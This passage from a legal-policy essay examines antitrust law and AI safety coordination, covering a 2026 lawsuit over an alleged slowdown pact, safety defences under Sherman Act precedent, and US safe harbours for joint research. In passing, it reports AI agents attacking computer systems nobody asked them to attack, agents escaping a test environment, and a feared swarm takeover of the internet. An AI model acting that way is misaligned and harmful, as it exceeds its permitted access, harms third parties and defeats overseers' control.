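Certification could concentrate that power further. The Linux Foundation's separate fund for x402, a standard for payments by agents, shows how this might happen. *The x402 Foundation Directed Fund Participation Agreement* gives the fund's governing board no say over the technical work, but lets it set up programmes to test whether products conform to the standard. Companies that pay $200,000 a year each appoint a member of that board, while all the smaller paying members share one seat. If AAIF did the same for a conduct rule, its largest sponsors could control who gets a certificate without packing a meeting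 as the steel companies did in *Allied Tube*.

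## The 2026 lawsuit over a coordinated slowdown, and safety as a defence

Four people who pay for AI services say in a lawsuit that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI publicly agreed in September 2026 to slow down AI. Such an agreement would go much further than a vote on an agent protocol, but the case raises two questions that also face anyone writing a conduct standard for agents: how much rivals can say to each other before they have made an agreement, and whether safety can justify an agreement that reduces competition.

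### Amodei's essay and the replies

The leading developers had been discussing a slowdown for months. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's institute said it expected the company to slow down or pause if other leading developers did so "in a verifiable manner". In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

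Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on September 12, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

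Amodei proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic committed to this alone. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. He added that pacing did not mean halting training, and that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

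Amodei's rivals responded the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei published at 10 a.m. New York time, and an hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Altman also promised to give outside evaluators access to OpenAI.

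The investor David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise people would know their call for a slowdown was a bid to capture the regulators. Another investor, Chamath Palihapitiya, said Amodei's plan would concentrate power in Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

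### The subscribers' claim

Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* on September 18 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the four companies behind these products made a horizontal agreement, meaning one between competitors, to improve them more slowly. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

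The plaintiffs argue that a subscriber pays for whatever model the company currently offers, so the subscription is worth less if the models improve more slowly. If the slowdown cost each of 10 million subscribers $2 a month for a year, the loss would be $240 million, and the companies would owe $720 million after trebling. This is an economic loss, which the states in the smog litigation could not show.

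The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs do not accuse the companies of inventing the dangers. Rowley's warning fits oddly with a claim about the value of subscriptions, but it anticipates the safety defence.

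None of the four companies immediately answered AP's request for comment on September 19. There is no public report of a later answer in court or of a ruling.

### Do public statements amount to an agreement?

Rivals can make an agreement under Section 1 without signing anything or meeting. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court looked for "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". The plaintiffs in *Buist* say the companies made their agreement openly, with Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies as acceptance. Stan notes that the plaintiffs cite only executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes.

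The first obstacle is *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, in which customers sued the regional telephone companies for staying out of each other's territories after Congress opened them to competition. The customers quoted Richard Notebaert, who ran one of the companies and had told a newspaper that entering a neighbour's territory might earn a quick dollar, "but that doesn't make it right". The Supreme Court still found too little to suggest an agreement, because each company had its own reasons to stay in its territory. The full newspaper article also showed that Notebaert thought the new business would be unsustainable.

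The subscribers have more than that, because one chief executive made a proposal and three others endorsed it within hours. *Interstate Circuit* (1939) helps them. In that case, a manager of Texas cinemas sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as addressees. He asked each to impose minimum ticket prices on cinemas that showed its films later. Each distributor knew the others had the same letter, and each would have lost business by acting alone. They went along with the main demands, and the Supreme Court held that accepting such an invitation was enough for a conspiracy. Amodei's essay likewise reached every competitor, and each could read the others' replies.

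But the distributors then did something specific, whereas the replies to Amodei contain no speed limit, date or list of models. OpenAI could have released a new model the next morning without breaking any promise made by its chief executive, Sam Altman. His "I agree" may be only an opinion about what the industry should do, and competitors are allowed to share opinions. A reply such as "we will hold our next model until March if you hold yours" would have been very different, because it offers a specific commitment in return for a competitor's.

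A lawsuit over airline baggage fees shows that a case based on public remarks can last for years even if the defendants win. In October 2008, the head of AirTran told investors that it was ready to charge for a first checked bag but had held off because Delta, its main competitor in Atlanta, did not charge. Delta announced a fee two weeks later, and AirTran followed within days. A judge let the passengers' lawsuit proceed in 2010. The airlines won in 2017 after years of exchanging documents, and an appeals court agreed with them in 2018. AirTran's remark is similar in form to the statement by Anthropic's institute that the company would probably slow down if others verifiably did so.

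The FTC can challenge an invitation to collude even if no one accepts it. In 2006 Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, settled FTC charges that it had used a call with analysts to invite its only rival to end a price war. The FTC brought that case under its own statute, which private plaintiffs cannot use.

Stan reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed on about September 15 that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. This may be the most useful fact for the subscribers, because private contact is harder to explain as public debate. If the judge lets the case proceed, the subscribers can demand the emails. They also allege that the coordination began months before September (Eastman, 2026, *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*). However, Lehane's remark does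 not show what the three companies were working on. They could have been comparing safety tests, which would be much easier to defend than a joint limit on progress.

The plaintiffs make a weaker argument from the companies' statements about an antitrust waiver. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver, and Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. The plaintiffs say Amodei's request proves that the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's reply proves intent. But a company that asks for permission may not have acted yet, and if judges treated every request for legal clarity as a confession, companies would stop asking. Altman's remark also referred to giving people confidence in AI safety, which a company can do without delaying anything.

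### Asking the government for help

The four companies may jointly ask for a law that slows them all down, because the Noerr-Pennington doctrine protects lobbying. The doctrine covers the employees' July statement and Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which asked for legislation on testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits. OpenAI had said in July that it hoped to contribute to work "led by the U.S. government", according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

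The plaintiffs seem to have written their complaint to avoid this defence. They say they do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption, and their claim concerns what the companies agreed to do in the meantime. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington stopped taking new court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se, even though its target was a government. A joint slowdown meant to last until Congress acts would run a similar risk. The immunity also does not keep the essays out of evidence, because a judge may admit evidence of lobbying to show the purpose of a separate agreement.

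### Has output fallen?

Under the per se rule, plaintiffs don't have to show that anything slowed down, because the agreement itself is the offence. To recover damages, they must show an actual loss, but a threatened loss is enough for an injunction. An injunction may be the more realistic remedy here, because the plaintiffs sued six days after the essay appeared.

No public measurement shows that progress has slowed since September 12. Nine days before the essay, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which made major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In November Amodei wrote that "everything is happening faster".

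A slowdown would be measurable in principle. Felstead reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has found that the length of the software tasks models can complete alone doubles about every four months, which is eightfold growth in a year. If the doubling took six months, the length would grow only fourfold, and a subscriber would end the year with a model that could handle tasks half as long as without the slowdown.

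Even then, the plaintiffs would have to connect the drop to an agreement. OpenAI said in August that it would slow Astra's development because of cybersecurity concerns, and it paused some frontier work after the attack on Hugging Face. It paused training again in late September, when its agents escaped a test environment for a second time. A company that has just lost control of its agents has good reason to pause training regardless of what its rivals do.

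Those pauses also weaken the inference that an agreement exists, because OpenAI slowed down alone, at least for a while. Courts treat conduct that would hurt a company acting alone as a sign that it expected its rivals to do the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) could support inferring an agreement on that basis, since a developer that slows down alone in a prisoner's dilemma loses ground.

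### The engineers who banned competitive bidding

If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, the companies will probably argue that it protected the public. The main precedent against that defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision.

The society had about 69,000 members, of whom some 12,000 were consulting engineers who designed projects such as bridges and factories. Its code of ethics barred them from competitive bidding. A client had to choose an engineer on background and reputation before discussing the fee. If they could not agree, the client had to end the negotiation before approaching another engineer. If the first engineer a town approached wanted $100,000 to design a bridge, the town had no easy way to learn that a second would have done the work for $80,000.

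The Justice Department sued the society over the ban in 1972. The society did not deny that the ban limited price competition. It argued that engineers who bid against each other would offer deceptively low prices and then skimp on the work to make a profit, and that people could die if a bridge or building failed. The trial judge rejected this defence without deciding whether bidding made engineering more dangerous, and the Supreme Court held that he was right to leave that question undecided.

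Justice John Paul Stevens explained that the rule of reason, despite its name, lets a court consider only whether a restraint promotes or suppresses competition. A court cannot consider whether competition is good for the public, because Congress settled that question in the Sherman Act. Stevens called the society's argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Act presumes that competition improves every part of a bargain, including safety, since a client who can compare offers can choose the more careful engineer.

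Stevens also refused to make an exception for dangerous work. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can kill people if badly made, and he wrote that exempting such products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute". An industry that believes competition is too dangerous has to persuade Congress to exempt it.

No justice thought the ban was lawful. Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented only from an order that barred the society from calling competitive bidding unethical in its published standards.

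### What the Court left open

The decision does not forbid every safety rule. Stevens accepted that professional services differ from other businesses and that ethical rules may "regulate and promote" competition. He called deception a proper subject for an ethical rule but found a ban on all bidding far too broad. The ban applied even to simple jobs and expert clients. The society could instead have punished engineers who bid dishonestly or signed unsafe designs.

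Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by William Rehnquist, wanted to leave more room for professional rules that might reduce competition but still be worth keeping. His example was minimum standards of competence, which can reduce the number of doctors. A certificate for AI agents would also set a minimum standard, and could reduce the number of agents on the market.

Later rulings differed. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), dentists defended their joint refusal to send X-rays to insurers by saying they feared insurers would deny patients necessary treatment. The Court rejected this defence because it relied on customers making bad choices if they had more information. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Court was more receptive to limits on dentists' advertising, because patients find it hard to judge dental work and a rule against misleading claims might help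 them choose and so improve competition.

### Two readings for AI

On the stricter reading, safety can never justify an agreement to compete less. The companies' best argument is that racing makes them careless, which resembles the engineers' argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe work. Felstead thinks courts are unlikely to accept that competition itself is too dangerous for a particular industry. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court repeated that requests for exemptions belong with Congress, and refused to give college sport special treatment for its educational aims.

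One practical reason for this strictness is that a judge who accepted the defence would have to decide how dangerous the next model is, largely on evidence from companies that profit from delay. Each company could spend less on research during a slowdown while keeping its customers, and a smaller competitor might never catch up.

The other reading is that AI is different in kind. Felstead sees some merit in it, because the possible harms are catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. The Court in *Professional Engineers* presumed that customers will reward a safer product. A town has good reason to pay for a safe bridge, but a subscriber who wants a faster coding agent has little reason to pay to protect strangers from a botnet. Even competition that works well may therefore supply too little safety. The engineers also worked under licensing laws and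 building codes, whereas Anthropic says no institution yet has both the authority and the technical capacity to decide when a model is too dangerous.

Defendants could find some support in *United States v. Brown University* (1993). The Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had agreed to offer the same financial aid to students admitted to more than one of them. An appeals court told the trial judge to consider whether the agreement opened the universities to poorer students. The court described this wider access partly as a benefit to competition, because it gave more people a choice of university.

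An American court is more likely to follow the strict reading. The Court knew in 1978 that it was deciding about harm to outsiders, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The size of the danger is new, but that is a better argument for legislation than for letting competitors decide privately how much risk the public should bear.

The companies would do better to argue that a particular rule makes the product work. Customers don't want an agent that escapes and attacks other companies, so a joint test for that fault resembles an ordinary quality standard. This argument would cover Amodei's common safety standards more easily than his limits on the rate of progress. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, likewise argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a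 waiver suggests. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse, but even they propose a structure for safety talks.

European law is slightly more willing to accept aims other than competition as a justification. In *Wouters* (2002), the EU Court of Justice upheld a Dutch bar rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants, because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary for the proper practice of law. In *European Superleague* (2023), however, the Court held that this reasoning cannot justify a restriction by object. After the AdBlue decision, a joint limit on technical development would probably count as one. The waiver Amodei wants would apply only in the United States, and Constantin (2026) writes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that companies have nobody to ask for one in Europe.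 They could still request a guidance letter from the European Commission.

### Four ways to arrange a pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed the most detailed scheme for a coordinated pause. Developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding ways to break into computer networks. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models. The developers would then investigate the danger and resume work once their models met agreed safety thresholds. Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves.

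| Design | What makes a developer pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Its own decision, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Its contract with an auditor that tests every developer's models | More defensible than a direct agreement, but one developer's failure still stops the others |
| Pausing agreement | Its promise to the other developers | High, and possibly illegal per se |
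| Legal requirement | A statute with capability thresholds | Largely gone, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

The legally safest private approach is also the least useful. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, asked all developers to pause for six months. None did, according to Felstead because they doubted the others would follow.

A promise alone would not give the developers that confidence. Suppose a developer could earn $100 million by secretly continuing during a pause, and an inspector had a one-in-four chance of catching it. The penalty would have to exceed $400 million to make cheating unprofitable. The developers would therefore have to define a breach, let the inspector in and put the fine in writing. These arrangements would give a plaintiff very strong evidence because, as Felstead points out, the features that make a pause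 effective also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

Embedded evaluators raise a milder form of this problem. Amodei calls them the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down. Anthropic's pledge is safe because it does not depend on what its rivals do. But if one evaluator worked inside several companies and told each that the others had slowed down, it could become the hub of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. It should report dangerous incidents to the public or a regulator and keep each company's training plans from the others.

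Published conditional policies are harder to classify. One developer might announce that it will pause whenever its competitors verifiably pause, and another might post the same policy a week later. Neither has promised the other anything, but the policies work much like the programs in Tennenholtz's game, which cooperate when their code matches. Under *Interstate Circuit*, a court could treat the second announcement as acceptance of the first, especially if both companies then stopped work.

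### What a signed promise would prove

The promise rule in the six-rule example, backed by the record and certification rules, lets agents make this kind of commitment, so a buyer and a seller who have never met can rely on each other.

The agents of two competing bike shops could also sign a commitment not to sell a certain model below $60. The commitment would name both shops, the price and the date, so *Twombly* would not block a lawsuit. The promise rule would make such a cartel more stable, but also much easier to prove.

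A worse flaw is that the rule as written obliges an agent to keep the $60 price even if its shop discovers what the agent has signed and wants to withdraw. The shop would have to break the standard to obey the law, and the breach would go into the pooled record. The developers should exempt unlawful commitments, let an owner cancel one at once and keep the cancellation off the agent's record. They would lose nothing by doing so, since a court would not enforce a price-fixing agreement anyway.

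With that change, the promise rule fits what *Professional Engineers* left open, because it promotes competition. Buyers who can rely on a stranger's promise have more sellers to choose from. The defence of the pricing rule, that undercutting drives sellers to offer prices they cannot honour, is nearly the same as the engineers' argument about low bids.

Agents could also use signed commitments to coordinate a pause of their own. Suppose thieves find a way to redirect money sent through a payment service, and the three developers' agents have all promised to stop using any service with such a flaw. The promise is meant to protect customers, but the service loses most of its business at once because competitors agreed to drop it. The developers could instead share the details of the flaw and each decide separately when their agents should stop using the service and when they should resume.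 Most would stop within the hour, since no user wants to lose money, and the service would have no joint refusal to complain about.

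## Existing US protections for joint research and standards work

US law already gives AI companies several ways to lower the antitrust risk of cooperating on safety, so they don't have to wait for a new waiver from Congress. These protect research and warnings about attacks fairly well, but most don't cover agreements about what each company sells.

### A notice that removes treble damages

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 1984 to cover joint research and extended it to joint production in 1993. Felstead (2026) writes in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that the Act's supporters thought the threat of lawsuits was holding back American technology.

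Under the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, two or more firms that do research, test prototypes, exchange research data or make a product together can qualify as a joint venture without forming a separate company. A court must judge their venture under the rule of reason, even if they haven't notified the government. If they have, a successful plaintiff recovers only its actual loss, plus interest and legal fees, instead of three times the loss.

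To notify the government of a venture, one member sends the Justice Department and the FTC a list of the members and a description of the venture's purpose within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The agencies then have 30 days to publish a short notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The limit on damages starts when the notice is published, or after the 30 days if the agencies are late. The agencies do not approve the venture, and they keep the rest of the filing confidential. The members must file again within 90 days whenever a member joins or leaves.

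The limit on damages also applies to claims under state antitrust law. A member that defeats a claim can recover its legal fees if the claim was frivolous or in bad faith.

The notice does not stop anyone from suing, and a court can still order the venture to end. The Act also has many exclusions. It does not protect members that exchange price or cost information the venture does not reasonably need, or that divide up a market. It also generally does not protect agreements that restrict what members produce or sell outside the venture, or what other research they do.

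If two AI developers jointly tested whether their models can break into computer networks, the Act would cover the tests and the exchange of results. If they also agreed not to release any model that failed, the Act would not cover that agreement, and a court could apply the per se rule to it. Felstead makes the same point about a coordinated pause, and suggests that Congress could amend the Act to allow temporary limits on output that reduce a specific risk.

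Just Security argues that the Act is of little use for AI security because researchers need to cooperate quickly and often have no formal contract. This is a good objection for emergencies, although developers could sign a general agreement on joint testing in advance and file it once. The objection is weak for agent standards, which take months to write.

### Standards bodies, but not the companies in them

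According to the FTC's summary, the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 amended the earlier law to give standards bodies the same protections. A body qualifies if it writes voluntary standards through procedures that provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. It can file a notice within 90 days of starting work on a standard.

The protection for standards work covers writing, revising and interpreting a standard, testing whether products comply with it, and setting rules on patents. Like the protection for joint ventures, it does not cover price fixing, market division or unnecessary exchanges of commercial information.

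Companies that take part in a standards body get much less protection than the body itself, because its legal definition excludes participants. A company still faces treble damages if its staff work directly on an unlawful standard and its business is likely to benefit. Congress explained in its findings that standards bodies do not stand to gain from antitrust violations and usually have limited resources to defend themselves. Plaintiffs could name them as codefendants even when they were unlikely to be liable.

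Those reasons don't apply to a company like Allied Tube, which stood to gain from keeping plastic conduit out of the electrical code. *Hydrolevel* shows the difference more clearly. If the same letter about boiler devices went out today and the engineering society had filed a notice, the society would probably owe only single damages, because the Act covers interpretations of a standard. The manufacturer whose employee helped plan the letter would still face treble damages. This is fair to the society, but it weakens the incentive the Supreme Court wanted to give it to supervise volunteers.

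AAIF might have trouble qualifying because its eight largest sponsors fill every seat on the technical committee, which is hard to reconcile with a balance of interests. A body that doesn't qualify remains subject to ordinary antitrust law, according to a rule of interpretation in *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 69*.

Under the two laws, a closed group of companies that registers as a joint venture can limit its members' liability to single damages, but members of an open standards body don't get that protection by taking part in its work. The exclusions narrow the closed group's advantage by removing protection for most commitments about products that members sell separately. Still, a company's lawyer might reasonably prefer the closed group for early research, even though an open body is less likely to harm competition.

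### Asking the government first

A company can describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. A company can't use either procedure to clear something it is already doing.

In July 2020 the Justice Department reviewed Avanci's plan to offer a single licence to patents needed to use the 5G mobile standard. The department concluded that the platform was "unlikely to harm competition", according to the International Center for Law & Economics. Each patent owner could still license its patents separately, which was an important safeguard. An agent standard could include a similar safeguard by letting each developer make its own arrangements outside the standard.

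A letter from the Justice Department can lose much of its value when the department's leadership changes. In February 2015 the department told IEEE, the engineering association behind the Wi-Fi standard, that it did not intend to challenge a new patent policy. The policy restricted when patent owners could ask a court to stop companies from using a standard. In September 2020 Makan Delrahim, who then led the antitrust division, wrote to IEEE that people had wrongly read the 2015 letter as an endorsement and that parts of the letter were out of date.

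The first IEEE letter took about four months, and both agencies' procedures often take months, according to Just Security. That may be acceptable for a standard that will last for years, but it is far too slow for developers that want to respond together to an attack the day after they discover it. One expert on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November panel asked for "prompt (!)" responses.

A favourable letter does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. It may help persuade a judge that a plan is reasonable, but a competitor could still sue for treble damages even after the department publishes the letter. Felstead suggests that the department could encourage AI developers to apply, which would make them less afraid of drawing attention by doing so.

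### Warnings about cyberattacks

The government has gone further to protect companies that share information about cyberattacks. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that sharing technical information such as attack signatures (patterns that identify a known attack) was "not likely to raise antitrust concerns". Knowing which malicious program is attacking a competitor does not help a company coordinate prices with that competitor.

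The statement did not bind private plaintiffs, and some companies remained cautious, so Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under this law, companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose, or when they help each other prevent or investigate an attack. This protection is much stronger than the one for joint ventures because it removes liability instead of reducing damages, and companies don't have to notify the antitrust agencies. But the law does not permit price fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or future competitive plans.

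The 2015 law is in force in early December 2026, but it will expire on December 11 unless Congress acts. Its original ten-year term ended in 2025, and Congress has since let it lapse and renewed it for short periods, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). The House version of the annual defence bill would extend it for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will support a long extension only if it comes with new limits on the federal cybersecurity agency, which he accuses of threatening free speech.

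On November 1, 35 business groups asked Congress for the ten-year extension. They argued that AI can now find and exploit software flaws so fast that defenders have to share information faster. Their concern is reasonable, since a company will hesitate to build a permanent warning system that depends on a law that may lapse every few months. If the law lapses, the 2014 statement still gives companies some reassurance.

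Neither the 2014 statement nor the law fits AI very well. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, notes that the statement focuses on items such as threat signatures and internet addresses. It cites the Frontier Model Forum, whose list of information worth sharing includes poisoned training data and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

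A developer that finds attackers using a certain internet address to steal its model could almost certainly warn its competitors under the 2015 law. It is less clear whether the law covers sharing a prompt that makes a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, because nobody has attacked a computer system in the usual sense. Felstead thinks the existing wording might cover some exchanges of AI research but recommends that Congress make this explicit. A bill introduced in July 2026 would partly do so.

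### Agreements that the government sponsors

The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers broader protection, but companies can't use it on their own. Under Section 708, federal officials can bring competitors together to make a "voluntary agreement" that serves national defence, which includes protecting critical infrastructure as well as meeting military needs. The attorney general must first find that no agreement with less effect on competition would achieve the purpose, and officials supervise the meetings.

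Companies that prove they acted within the agreement have a defence against federal and similar state antitrust claims, unless they acted in order to violate antitrust law. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure to let makers and distributors of medical supplies coordinate during the pandemic.

This tool could in principle cover conduct that the others exclude, such as a joint delay in releasing a model that can attack power grids. But the government has to want the agreement and take responsibility for it, and officials would find it much harder to explain why national defence requires a rule on how agents negotiate second-hand sales.

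### The guidelines the agencies withdrew

From 2000 to 2024, companies could also consult the federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors. These included a "safety zone" in which federal agencies were unlikely to challenge firms that together held no more than 20% of each affected market. Four firms with 4% each would qualify, but three firms with 10% each would need a closer analysis. The zone did not cover collaborations that worked like mergers, or agreements that were illegal per se or so clearly harmful that the agencies would challenge them without studying the market.

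A separate zone protected joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. Two leading AI developers could perhaps have used this zone for joint safety research if three competitors had the skills and incentive to do similar work.

The guidelines would have been less useful for an agent standard. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, points out in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* that they expressly excluded standard-setting. It adds that the agencies have also withdrawn other statements on standards without replacing them.

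When the agencies withdrew the guidelines on December 11, 2024, they said the text no longer reflected the case law, did not address technologies such as AI and algorithmic pricing, and risked creating safe harbours with "no basis in federal antitrust statutes". ICLE replies that the safety zones never changed the law and only showed companies which cases the agencies were unlikely to bring. That is correct, but it also means the zones did not protect companies from private lawsuits.

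Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, opposed the withdrawal. He now chairs the commission. When it and the Justice Department opened their inquiry into new guidance on February 23, 2026, he said the previous administration had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment". The agencies asked for comments by April 24 on which kinds of collaboration and which new technologies needed guidance.

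### What commenters asked for

Many of the comments on AI asked for new safe harbours, though for different activities. The venture capital firm a16z (2026), which invests in AI startups, wanted protection for joint AI benchmarks, open standards, interoperability and warnings about cyberattacks or the misuse of AI. Alden Abbott of the Mercatus Center, a former FTC general counsel, proposed safe harbours or presumptions of legality for work on standards, safety testing and interoperability. The Competitive Enterprise Institute wanted safe harbours to also cover safety problems that involve no attacker, such as models that state falsehoods or whose behaviour drifts over time.

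ICLE wanted the 20% zone back and a 25% zone for research. It also proposed a safe harbour for sharing data, whatever the companies' market share, on four conditions:

- An independent third party runs the exchange.
- Companies share only aggregated or anonymised data.
- The data contain no current prices, output or business plans.
- Everyone in the market can take part on equal terms.

ITIF asked the agencies to confirm that standards bodies generally help competition, and to make clear that a patent owner may harm competition if it deceives such a body with a false promise to license on FRAND terms.

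a16z supported safe harbours but said that exchanges of future prices, output and innovation plans should remain "highly suspect". That would leave the timing rule in the six-rule example unprotected, because it is an agreement about when to release new features.

The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia opposed special treatment for particular industries. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026), they also argued that an information exchange should not get automatic protection just because the data are old, aggregated or held by an intermediary. This conflicts directly with ICLE's proposal. The conflict matters in practice because the group includes California and New York, which new federal guidelines would not bind.

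Antitrust experts have been more receptive to safe harbours than to exemptions. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), several members of a panel that includes former federal enforcers asked the agencies to restore the safety zones. One wanted to revive a 1996 statement on health care that companies in many industries had relied on when exchanging price and cost information. The statement required an independent party to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old and come from at least five contributors, with none supplying more than 25% of any statistic.

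In November 2026 the Chamber asked whether an agreement to slow the release of new AI capabilities needed special protection. Most of the panel opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. One expert warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that Congress would write rules that new technology would soon make obsolete, whereas agencies can change their guidance more easily.

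Ferguson appears to share some of these doubts. In September he questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions to limit development, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. No new guidelines had appeared by November 17, when the Chamber published its panel's answers.

### What the three developers could file

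The three developers of the six-rule example could protect some of their standard, but not the parts that most need protection.

| Rule | Best available protection | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Format rule | A joint venture notice for designing and testing the format | Treble damages if they bind each other to use only this format |
| Promise rule | A joint venture notice for testing whether agents keep commitments | Treble damages over terms they impose on users' deals |
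| Record rule | The 2015 law, for records of cyberattacks | Ordinary liability for records of broken deals |
| Certification rule | A business review letter | Private and state lawsuits |
| Pricing rule | None | Treble damages and possible criminal charges |
| Timing rule | None | Treble damages, possibly under the per se rule |

Developers should start with the joint venture notice, which costs little and requires no approval. If they signed a written agreement on March 1, they would have until May 30 to file, but they should file sooner because the limit on damages applies only to lawsuits filed after the notice takes effect. The notice should describe the research and testing accurately, since the limit covers only conduct within the notice's scope.

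Suppose the startup sues and proves that it lost $10 million. If the loss came from a flaw in the jointly designed format, it could recover $10 million plus interest and fees. If the loss came from certified agents refusing to deal with it, it could recover $30 million, because the refusal restricts what the developers' products do in the market. If both contributed, the court would have to decide how much of the loss each had caused, which could take years.

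The 2015 law would help with only a small part of the record rule. If an agent tried to break into a shop's computer system, the developers could share the agent's network address and a description of the attack. The law would not cover a record of an agent backing out of buying a bike, because breaking a promise is not an attack. The old health care statement would not have helped either, because it required five contributors and there are only three developers.

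The developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter on the certification and record rules, preferably after giving outsiders a vote and moving the records to an independent body. They should first delete the pricing and timing rules, because otherwise the request would describe a probable violation to the department that prosecutes such cases. Even if the agencies restored the safety zone for collaborations with up to 20% of a market, the developers would not qualify, because their agents handle 80% of purchases made through agents.

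Moving the whole standard to an open body would reduce the chance of a violation, and the body could file its own notice. The developers would still risk treble damages if their engineers helped write an unlawful rule. They would also need a separate analysis for Europe, where these US notices and letters have no legal effect.

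## The 2026 bill to exempt AI security collaboration

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let AI developers share information about certain dangers, and agree to delay a model, without violating antitrust law. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced it in the House. The bill would protect companies much more than a joint venture notice, which only limits damages. But it would not protect any part of the six-rule example as written.

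The sponsors present the bill mainly as a defence against distillation. According to a one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), Anthropic caught Chinese developers using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That is about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for each account to pass for a busy customer. If the operation had been spread evenly over three developers, each would have seen about 220 exchanges per account, and they would have had a better chance of noticing the pattern by sharing information.

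### Six risks and two protected activities

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* applies only to six "covered" risks from AI:

- theft, distillation, weaponisation or deployment by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an entity they control, in a way that significantly threatens national security
- substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
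- disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, that is likely to have a significant impact on security or on public health or safety
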